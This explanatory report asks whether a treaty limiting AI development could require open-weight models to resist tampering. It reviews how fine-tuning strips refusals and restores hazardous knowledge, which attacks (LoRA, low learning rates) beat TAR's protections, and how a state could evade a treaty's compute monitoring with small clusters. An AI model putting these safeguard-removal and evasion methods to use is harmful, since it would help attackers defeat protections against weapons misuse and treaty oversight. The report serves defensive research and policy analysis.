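# Tamper-resistant base models as a condition for permitting open AI models under a treaty

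## The treaty problem and the proposed condition

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some researchers who fear the effects of very capable AI have drafted international treaties to limit its development. Open-weight models are a problem for any such treaty because a signatory could secretly train a permitted model further into a forbidden one. This would take a small part of the computing power needed to build the forbidden model from scratch, and inspectors who look for large computing centres might never notice it.

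One possible answer is to let developers publish a model only after training it to make harmful retraining much more expensive. Tampering here means changing a model's parameters, or the intermediate numbers it computes while running, to undo a protection or add a forbidden ability. A model is tamper-resistant if tampering with it costs much more than tampering with an ordinary model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest draft treaty to date, does not contain such a condition, and neither do the related proposals that come closest to it. The case for the condition rests instead on technical research into the protective methods and on calculations about how a treaty would detect cheating.

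### How developers train and release a model

A language model is a program that turns input text into output text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights and runs a vast body of text through the model. The model predicts each next fragment of the text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and skill, but it only continues the text a user gives it and does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones.

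Post-training is any training after that point. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use both methods to turn a base model into an assistant, to improve its mathematics and programming, and to train it to refuse certain requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use the same methods, which can undo the effects of the developer's post-training.

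The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that treaty drafts use as a reference, performs up to 989 trillion of these per second in a common 16-bit number format. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same capacity.

A developer that keeps a model closed runs it on its own servers, where it can filter requests, block accounts and correct faults. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier international review to make the point that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A user can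 fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or undo the developer's safety training.

### A treaty that counts arithmetic steps

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley drafted the agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist today, and they describe their numerical limits as guesses. Other work has still used the design as a starting point. For example, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on computing power and asks when states should relax it.

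The authors would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the size of the training run instead. Article IV bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A party that plans a run above 10²² FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without approval. Article V requires any group of linked or co-located chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility under monitoring.

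The limit on hardware restricts how quickly a developer can reach the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The other times in the table follow by proportion.

| Size of run | Time on 16 H100s | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | under 2 hours | free |
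| 10²¹ FLOP | about 18 hours | free |
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | above this, report and await approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 73 days | above this, no post-training |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | above this, no training at all |

Pre-training a banned model on undeclared chips would take two years, which is a real obstacle, and the paper relies on this. But a cheating state could reach the limit on post-training in ten weeks, which is much less of an obstacle, using one cluster of the largest size that may stay undeclared. It would break the duty to report after the first week, but the hardware rule would not stop it.

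Inspectors would also be unlikely to find the chips. The authors think inspectors can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls a cluster of 8 H100-equivalents small enough to be effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

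The draft treaty limits post-training separately because of open-weight models. According to the notes on Article IV, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many would already be public when a treaty took effect. The notes conclude that preventing large modifications of these models is feasible, but preventing their use is not. For the same reason, the draft counts any training on a model older than the agreement as post-training, however long the run.

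This reasoning is sound for large modifications, but it leaves small ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that Scher and colleagues use as a reference point, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a run just under the reporting threshold would use a third of one per cent of that. The draft also has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recognise that a developer might split one large run into many small ones, and they suggest requiring every run to begin from random weights that a verifier can reproduce. That check cannot help here, because fine-tuning an open-weight model always begins from trained weights. An inspector who sees a modest run cannot tell from its starting point whether it is an honest adaptation or part of a secret programme.

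### How much a small run can change

How much a given amount of post-training can achieve depends on the goal. Removing safeguards takes relatively little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that it can be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

Post-training takes the most compute when it adds a new level of ability. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, started from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and gained its reasoning skill in post-training. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, against 3×10²⁴ for V3. At face value the difference is 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what V3 took and ten times the draft's limit on post-training. But both totals are rounded estimates, and subtracting one from the other magnifies the relative error, so the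 true difference could be much smaller. The comparison supports only the loose conclusion that a major gain in reasoning took less compute than the base model did, and possibly far less.

That share will probably change. Developers can use as much computing power for reinforcement learning as they think worthwhile, and they publish too little for outsiders to track how the split between pre-training and post-training changes between model generations. If the share grows, a state that wants to copy the latest gains must spend more and becomes easier to notice. Two developments could instead make copying harder to notice. Scher and colleagues regard an innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to their agreement, partly because it could come with little warning. Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which most of the cost of training goes into running existing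 models to generate high-quality practice data, and changing the weights accounts for only a small fraction. Controls designed to detect large-scale training would miss most of that work.

### Where the condition comes from

No article of the MIRI draft regulates the publication of weights, and the term "tamper-resistant" refers in the draft to mechanisms built into chips. The closest provision on open models is in an appendix of steps that governments could take now. Scher and colleagues recommend there that governments work with China on standards for open model weights and for evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but they do not mention resistance to retraining. Article XIII allows the Coalition Technical Body to test models from declared training runs, and Article IV gives it access to the final weights. The tests are used to judge whether the treaty's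 thresholds need revision, not whether a developer may publish the weights.

Scher and Thiergart come closer in their catalogue of possible verification tools. In one entry, states agree on knowledge too dangerous for any model to have and filter it out of the training data, and verifiers re-run parts of the training to check. In another, developers try to erase such knowledge after training through "unlearning", a form of post-training. They note that unlearning may have to withstand fine-tuning, depending on the risk, and judge the techniques of 2024 insufficient. They don't connect either idea to the release of open weights. Scher's later list of 28 mechanisms includes preventing the spread of models that can do AI research, but it has no entry for hardening them against tampering.

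*Beyond the Binary* (2026) asks developers of open-weight models to build safeguards into the model itself and concedes that the methods are still at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names tamper resistance as a key goal for research on open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* combines several measures against the threat of fine-tuning, including logs of training runs, caps on computing power for unverified work, and new safety tests after a model is changed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives an example of a test that a model must pass first. Under this rule, developers would test frontier models for the access they give to weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment.

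The proposed condition combines this last kind of rule with the property that is a research goal in the Singapore document. None of these texts states the condition outright, so none should be credited with it.

### What a model would have to resist

A hardened (tamper-resistant) model might resist attempts to remove its refusals, teach it about dangerous subjects, or raise its general ability. A method that prevents one of these changes may not prevent the others.

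Refusals are the most fragile safeguard. When a developer trains a model to decline questions about nerve agents, the knowledge behind the answers usually stays in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote 2023 work by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It tends to lay a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further fine-tuning brings the hidden capability back. Because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything new, a few dozen examples can be enough to strip the safeguards from an ordinary model.

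If the model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals does not help an attacker. The attacker must then find suitable texts and train the model on them, which takes more data, more computing power and some understanding of the subject. The practical test is how quickly fine-tuning restores an ability. If a short run is enough, the ability was probably hidden all along. By this standard, much of the work on unlearning has hidden knowledge without removing it. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights.

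Resistance to general improvement is a different problem, because a state can make a model a better programmer or AI researcher without any forbidden texts. It can train the model on ordinary mathematics and code, using the same methods that a university or hospital would use to adapt the model to its own work. Developers have no list of dangerous facts to leave out, and any protection strong enough to stop the state may well prevent these legitimate uses too.

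This last kind of resistance is the one that matters for the MIRI draft, because the draft aims to stop progress towards superintelligence and its Article I forbids activities that materially advance it. An open-weight model could keep refusing every question about pathogens while secret post-training turned it into a capable AI researcher. The model would pass a test of its refusals, or of its ignorance of biology, but the treaty would still have failed. A treaty about biological weapons would have the opposite priority. Any clause on tamper resistance would therefore have to specify which change the model must resist.

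Even if tamper resistance worked completely, people could sometimes get much better performance from a model without changing its weights, by giving it better instructions or tools. The notes on Article XIII mention that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical measure.

### The cost of tampering

To compare protections, or to write a requirement into a treaty, one needs a definition of how hard a model is to tamper with. Let M be a model, let a be an attack, meaning any procedure that alters the model, and let a(M) be the altered model. Choose a level of harm h, such as a score on a test of AI research skills, and a level of general usefulness u. The cost of tampering is then

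C(M; h, u) = the minimum of cost(a), over all attacks a for which harm(a(M)) ≥ h and usefulness(a(M)) ≥ u.

In words, it is the minimum cost to an attacker of bringing the model to harm level h while keeping its usefulness at u or above. The usefulness condition excludes attacks that achieve little, such as one that makes a model willing to discuss a pathogen but unable to write a coherent paragraph. Some protections are designed to produce this outcome. Cost can be measured in money, working time, data or FLOP. FLOP is the natural unit for a treaty that tracks chips, though it leaves out the labour of the specialists who devise the attack.

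The cost multiplier is the cost of tampering with a hardened model divided by the cost for the same model unhardened, with h and u the same in both cases:

R = C(hardened M; h, u) ÷ C(unhardened M; h, u).

A multiplier is of little use to a treaty negotiator who doesn't know how much compute the attack takes to begin with. Suppose an attack on an unhardened model takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s deliver in about ten minutes. A multiplier of ten raises this to less than two hours. A multiplier of a thousand raises it to a week, and the attack reaches the draft's reporting threshold only at that point. If the attack took 10²² FLOP to begin with, a multiplier of ten would be enough to reach the threshold for the ban on post-training. A workable clause would set a minimum for C itself, whatever multiplier that required.

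The definition is hard to apply in practice, mainly because the minimum is taken over every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of, while an experimenter can try only some. The cheapest successful attack in an experiment therefore gives only an upper bound on the cost of tampering, and later attacks can only lower it. If every attack in the experiment fails, the result is weaker still, since it shows only that these attacks did not work at the budgets tested.

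An experimental cost multiplier is one upper bound divided by another, so it can be too high or too low. It is probably too high, because attackers have had years of practice on unhardened models and know the cheap methods, while the best attack on a new protection may take time to discover.

The definition also concerns a single model, but a cheating state can choose among many and will take whichever published model gets it to h with the fewest resources. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are already public. By the figures in the MIRI draft, they took about 4×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than the draft would allow for any future pre-training without a special exemption. A condition on new releases would not cover them. It would start to matter once permitted models could reach levels of harm that the old ones cannot. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen because better algorithms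 and data make later models more capable for the same amount of training.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the condition comes down to five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Open-weight models make cheating cheap.
2. Training can raise the cost of tampering.
3. The rise survives the efforts of a state.
4. The extra cost deters cheating or exposes it.
5. Inspectors can confirm the protection before release.

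The claim that cheating would take few resources has the strongest evidence: people remove safeguards easily, and there is a large gap in size between a pre-training run and the runs that the draft leaves unmonitored. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that monitoring is easiest while obtaining a dangerous model requires pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, and that releasing a capable model to the public removes that requirement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models share this weakness. Researchers carried out the same fine-tuning attack on the open-weight Llama-2 and, through its developer's paid service, on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

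This objection is weaker than it seems for a lone criminal, because a company that sells fine-tuning can monitor how its customers use it. It has more force for states, since a government with a leading AI developer on its territory can order the developer to hand over closed weights and does not need to download open ones. The condition would mainly restrain states without such a developer and secret groups that cannot risk approaching one.

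Some results so far on whether training can raise the cost are encouraging. Researchers have tried training models against simulated attacks, building models that break when someone retrains them, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* singles out the last of these and reports that filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning biological hazards as post-training methods did. This figure compares filtering with other protections, so it is not a cost multiplier as defined above. It also covers only one field of knowledge and does not measure general improvement.

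A protection that defeats hobbyists may still fail against a government, which can pay for specialists, failed attempts and, as Scher and Thiergart stress, much inefficiency. Defining cost as a minimum matters most here, because a state needs to find a cheap attack only once and can then use it on every copy, and perhaps on every model with the same protection.

Exposure looks more promising than deterrence against a state. Few governments would drop a programme they thought vital because its computing bill had risen from a thousand dollars to a hundred thousand. Exposure works only if the attack needs more compute than the state can hide. By the figures in the table, a state willing to wait six months can get about 2.5×10²³ FLOP from 16 undeclared H100s, so it would need a bigger cluster only if tampering took more than that. The state might also use declared chips. Scher and Thiergart favour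 slowing the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, which would cripple very large training runs but leave smaller ones largely unaffected. At the same speed per chip, one such group passes 10²² FLOP in less than a day and 10²³ in just over a week, so inspectors would also need a way to see what it is running.

Before a model is released, inspectors have to confirm that it resists tampering, because it can't be withheld afterwards. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Inspectors would therefore have to attack the model themselves, and their results would give only an upper bound on the cost of tampering. They would also have a deadline and a budget, while a state that downloads the model has years to study it and can use methods developed after its release. Scher and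 colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, a trend that their ban on certain AI research is meant to stop. If the ban were not fully effective and the cost of tampering fell at the same rate, a protection that made tampering ten times as expensive on the day of release would lose that advantage in about two years.

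## Training a model against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training adjusts a model until it declines harmful requests, but does not account for further training by someone else. At each step of fine-tuning, the algorithm measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss fastest (the gradient), and makes that change. If the model still has the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses, it starts out close to a low loss on harmful answers and needs few steps to get there.

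A test in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the effort involved. It used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. Prompts designed to get round the model's refusals succeeded 14.7% of the time. After the model was trained on ten passes through 541 sample conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions, such prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time on average. The training took about 170 steps, at 32 conversations per step.

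*Safety Anchor* (2026) groups many existing defences by what they try to hold fixed, such as the model's weights, the direction of its gradients or its internal activations, and argues that attackers bypass them easily. A model has so many weights that fine-tuning can reach the harmful behaviour by another route, and the harmful knowledge is spread too widely for a developer to locate and remove all of it. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that some of these defences also require control over fine-tuning, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

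Tamirisa and colleagues developed tampering attack resistance (TAR), which builds the protection into the weights before release. During training, they repeatedly attack a copy of the model and then adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

### How TAR works

The developer needs a set of texts, D_TR, on the dangerous subject and a set of harmless texts, D_retain. The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights.

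TAR begins with an initial safeguard that makes the model appear ignorant of the subject. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. Tamirisa and colleagues assign a fixed random direction to each token and train the model until its hidden states on dangerous text point in those directions. At the same time, they continue ordinary training on harmless text so that the model keeps its other abilities. The resulting weights are called θ_G0.

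The main training then repeats a cycle, starting with a simulated attack known as the inner loop. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. In its simplest form, each step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α ∇L_LM(θₖ; xₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, 63.

Here θ₀ is the current θ, xₖ is the batch of text the attacker uses at step k, L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, ∇ is the gradient, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The attacked copy is a(θ).

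The program next measures how much the attacked copy has learned, using dangerous texts that the simulated attacker did not train on. This measurement is the tamper-resistance loss:

L_TR(a(θ); D_TR) = −H, where H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ.

In this formula, pᵥ is the probability that the attacked copy assigns to v as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is the entropy of the prediction, averaged over the text. It is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens and highest when it gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3, with its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.8. Making L_TR small therefore means leaving the attacker with a model that predicts tokens at random on the dangerous subject.

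Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy after trying a simpler objective. That objective, from an earlier method by Peter Henderson and colleagues, rewards the defender directly for a high prediction loss during the attack. The Llama model trained with it learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps, so an attacker who persisted a little longer would have succeeded. With entropy, the loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

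A second loss preserves the model's usefulness:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θG0(x)‖²].

E is the average over harmless texts x, and h_θ(x) denotes the hidden states that the model with weights θ produces on x. The first term trains the model to keep predicting harmless text well. The second term penalises any difference between its hidden states and those of the model with only the initial safeguard.

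The whole procedure looks for the weights that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(a(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain),

where this E is the average over the simulated attacks a, and the two λs set the relative importance of resistance and usefulness. At the end of each cycle, the program discards the attacked copy and updates the original weights:

θ_new = θ − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain).

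The learning rate of this outer update is η, and g_TR and g_retain are the gradients of the two losses. Computing g_TR exactly would require tracking how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting weights, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR approximates it by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones, as if the changes made by the attack did not depend on the starting weights. It also measures the loss at several points along each simulated attack, for example every four steps, so that one run counts as many attacks of different lengths. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these cycles.

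The training for refusals used the same cycle but a different tamper-resistance loss, which is lower when the attacked copy still favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

### Why the loss comes after the attack

Measuring the loss before the attack would reward a model for appearing ignorant at release. Earlier unlearning methods already achieved this, but the effect did not last. Tamirisa and colleagues separated the two stages of TAR in an experiment on biology knowledge. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where random guessing scores 25%.

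| Protection | General questions | Dangerous questions before attack | Dangerous questions after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

With the initial safeguard alone, the model appeared to lack dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning restored most of it. Nearly all the resistance to tampering came from training against simulated attacks. The safeguard is still necessary, because without it the model would answer 47% of the dangerous questions correctly without any attack. The safeguard also accounts for much of the loss in general ability.

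A model's resistance depends heavily on which attacks the developer simulates. For biology, TAR used six simulated attackers with different texts and learning rates. Two of them trained on harmless text first and switched to dangerous text partway through. The researchers added this pair because similar attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. Adding it reduced the accuracy that real attacks of this type reached on the dangerous questions from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy across all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The researchers see this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, a developer who had not thought of this attack would have released a much less resistant model and learned of the weakness too late to patch it.

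### The authors' own tests

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) reported the latest results in the version of their paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They hardened separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against relearning biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then attacked the biology model in 26 ways and each of the others in 24, normally for 500 steps. The dangerous questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests expert knowledge close to the hazardous material but not knowledge of the hazards themselves. All figures except the number of attacks are percentages of correct answers.

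| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Dangerous questions, unhardened model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Dangerous questions, hardened model | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| The same after attack, average | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| The same after the most successful attack | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| General questions, unhardened model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General questions, hardened model | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

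On average, the hardened models' accuracy stayed close to random guessing under attack, a large advance on earlier work. The same attacks restored 64.9% accuracy in a biology model protected by RMU, a well-known unlearning method.

A treaty should rely on the result of the most successful attack rather than the average, however, because a cheating state needs only one attack that works. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, two reached 43 and 44%, and six got above 50%. The most successful reached 68%, almost the score of the unhardened model. By the earlier definition of the cost of tampering, removing the biology protection therefore took at most one 500-step run, provided that the attacked model remained useful enough in general, which the paper does not report for each attack. The protections in chemistry and cybersecurity held up better, although the unhardened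 model knew less about those subjects. The most successful attack on each still recovered about half of the unhardened model's margin over random guessing.

The six attacks that got above 50% used ordinary methods. Two used a learning rate one-tenth of the lowest in the simulated attacks, and two repeatedly lowered and reset the learning rate. The other two, including the most successful, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. Two attacks using dangerous texts that the developers had kept out of the hardening reached at most 24%. TAR resisted unfamiliar data better than unfamiliar settings, which an attacker can easily change.

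Five hundred steps is also a very small attack by the standards of the draft treaty. If each step processes 64 texts of 256 tokens, the length of some of the paper's truncated biology texts, the run covers about 8 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP for a model of this size. That is roughly 1/25,000 of the draft's reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could in principle do that much computation in under a minute.

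TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, they succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

Hardening lowered the three knowledge models' accuracy on general questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Developers can choose a milder setting by reducing λ_TR. In biology, reducing it from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised accuracy on dangerous questions after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

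Ordinary users could still adapt the models. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biology model improved by 5 points on economics questions and only 2 on dangerous ones. But if a user's data includes some dangerous text, the whole model may perform poorly afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues found that attacks which failed to restore the dangerous knowledge also left the model with low general ability. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. The economics result also suggests that a state could keep improving a hardened model in any subject outside the protected one, which TAR was never meant to prevent.

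### Corrections since the first version

The first version of the paper, from 2024, claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while the ICLR version claims resistance to hundreds. The first version reported 28 biology attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. Average accuracy on dangerous biology questions after these attacks was 31.3%.

Two faults caused the change. The supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of dangerous material, which left a weakness that users could exploit through prompts alone. A bug in a software library had also replaced the authors' random seeds with a default, so the test attacks used data only in orders already used during hardening. The authors looked into these problems after an independent team led by Xiangyu Qi found that the results changed with the order of the data. They retrained the models and repeated each attack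 three times with different seeds. The protection now holds fairly consistently for 500 steps and varies from run to run at 1,000.

The correction matters for the treaty because a state can repeat an attack with as many orderings as it likes and keep the best result. The published figure for each attack is an average of three runs, so the best of the three may have been more effective than the average.

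### Changing the hidden states directly

TAR is slow to train because it simulates the attacker's fine-tuning. A different approach tries to damage the internal representations that an attacker would build on. *Representation Noising* (Domenic Rosati and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model so that its hidden states on harmful inputs resemble random noise. The loss compares the overall distribution of those states with that of random noise, so it does not need a target for each token. If the method works, the hidden states no longer carry the information that a short fine-tuning run would exploit, and the attacker has to teach the model the harmful material again.

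The method did poorly when Tamirisa and colleagues tested it. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Rosati and colleagues had treated, harmful prompts succeeded 18.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 74.5% afterwards. That is no better than the ordinary Llama 3 model, although results from different base models are not strictly comparable. The initial safeguard in TAR also sends hidden states in random directions, and it gave little protection by itself. Both results suggest that fine-tuning can easily undo this scrambling unless the model is also trained to resist such attacks.

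Circuit breaking pushes a model's hidden states on harmful prompts away from their original values, so that the model produces nonsense instead of a harmful answer. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) extends this with a method called Triplet, which also gathers the harmful states into one cluster and keeps harmless states away from it. The model then gives much the same uninformative reply to every harmful request.

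For each batch of examples, let h be a hidden state in the original model, h′ the corresponding state in the model under training, and c the average of the new harmful states. With d as a measure of distance and m as a required margin, the two main losses are

L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m), for harmful examples, and

L_harmless = max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + m), for harmless ones.

The harmful loss reaches zero once a state is closer to the cluster than to its old position by at least the margin. The harmless loss does the reverse, keeping a state closer to its old position than to the cluster. Simko and colleagues sum the two losses and a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts.

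Triplet also includes a simulated attacker, but unlike TAR's, it changes the model's activations while the model runs and never fine-tunes the weights. A model that already refuses plain requests produces few harmful hidden states to train against, so Simko and colleagues insert a small attack module between two of the model's layers and train it to force harmful answers. They use the resulting hidden states as harder training examples and periodically retrain the module as the model improves.

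The tests match that design. On Llama 3, the success rate of attacks that alter the numerical form of a prompt inside the model fell from 29% to 5%, and the success rate of one strong attack using ordinary text fell from 14% to 0%. The first kind counts as tampering, since it requires access to the model's internals. But the abstract contains no claim about fine-tuning, and there is good reason not to assume that Triplet resists it. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, circuit breaking was the best protection against harmful prompts before fine-tuning, when 1.4% of them succeeded, and the worst afterwards, when 84.8% did. Hossain and colleagues, who list Triplet as CRL, found that it resisted malicious fine-tuning almost no better than an unprotected model.

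Triplet builds more on circuit breaking than on TAR. No later method in *TamperBench* clearly improves on TAR against a determined attacker. Booster, for instance, tries to weaken the effect of harmful gradients, but it also failed against full-strength attacks in that comparison.

### What hardening costs

Tamirisa and colleagues used eight NVIDIA A100s, the generation before the H100, and did not publish the running time, but the compute can be roughly estimated from their method. With 750 cycles of 64 attack steps each, hardening one model takes 48,000 simulated steps, about 100 times as many as a single 500-step test attack. On the same assumptions as before, this comes to about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, plus some for the outer updates. Simko and colleagues report about 2,000 GPU-hours for all their training and experiments on Triplet, so hardening a single model must have taken less. Either amount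 is small for a company that trains its own models.

All the hardened models in this work are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also attacked unprotected models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, but did not harden any of that size. None of the models tested comes close to the most capable open-weight models, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the compute needed for larger models as an unsolved problem.

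Longer attacks may be a bigger obstacle than larger models. When Tamirisa and colleagues increased the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the hardened model resisted real attacks for longer, so developers can increase resistance by using more computing power. But if the present ratio held and hardening took 100 times as much computing power as the attack it was meant to withstand, protection against a 10²² FLOP attack, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unreported, would take 10²⁴ FLOP. That is as much as the draft allows for training a whole model, and ten times its limit on post-training. The true ratio at that scale could be much lower, since TAR already resists some attacks several times longer than those it simulates.

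## Models built to fail when someone retrains them

A developer fixes the strength of a model's protection before release, and an attacker then decides how long to retrain the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) treats this imbalance as the main weakness of the fifteen defences it surveys. A model that broke under harmful retraining would seem to remove the imbalance, since longer training would only damage the model more.

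Researchers call such models self-destructing, but they use the name for two different ideas. In task blocking, retraining the model for a forbidden task works no better than starting from random weights, and the rest of the model stays intact. In collapse, the attempt ruins the whole model, including the abilities the attacker wanted to keep. Task blocking keeps harm below the level h, while collapse lets harm rise only if usefulness falls below u. Zloczower and colleagues make much the same distinction and reserve "self-destruction" for collapse, although the paper that introduced the term was about task blocking.

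### Blocking one task

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) responded to the early leaks of model weights. Licences and access rules stop working once the weights circulate, so the researchers looked for a protection inside the model. They wanted to raise the computing power, data and skill needed for misuse until an attacker "would rather start from scratch".

They define success by comparing the published weights θ with random weights θ_r. Suppose the attacker has n examples of the forbidden task, Dₙ, and can try various training procedures f. The advantage of having the published model is

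A_data(n) = max score(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max score(f(θ_r, Dₙ)),

where each maximum runs over all the procedures that the attacker can afford to try. If the result is zero or less, the published model does not help an attacker who is short of data. An attacker with plenty of data gains by saving computation instead:

A_compute(p) = cost of reaching score p from θ_r − cost of reaching score p from θ.

A treaty needs the second measure, the computation that tampering takes. An attacker can always discard the published weights, so no protection can make tampering take more computation than training a comparable model from scratch. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that limit is two years on the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves undeclared. Perfect task blocking would therefore restore the obstacle the draft relies on. However, Henderson and colleagues tested only the data measure and left computation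 to later work.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), is the ancestor of TAR and repeats the same kind of cycle. After a simulated attack of K steps on the forbidden task, which produces weights θ₁ to θ_K, the program updates the original weights:

θ_new = θ − η ∇[L_permitted(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_forbidden(θₖ)].

Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, the update lowers the loss on the permitted task and raises the average loss the attacker reaches on the forbidden one. The program also trains the simulated attacker by adjusting its learning rate and final layer, so the model has to resist increasingly effective attacks.

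When a forbidden task has only two possible answers, the easiest way for a model to reach a high loss is to give the wrong answer every time, but an attacker could exploit such a model by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore refits the attacker's final output as well as it can before measuring the loss, so that a consistently wrong model no longer produces a high loss.

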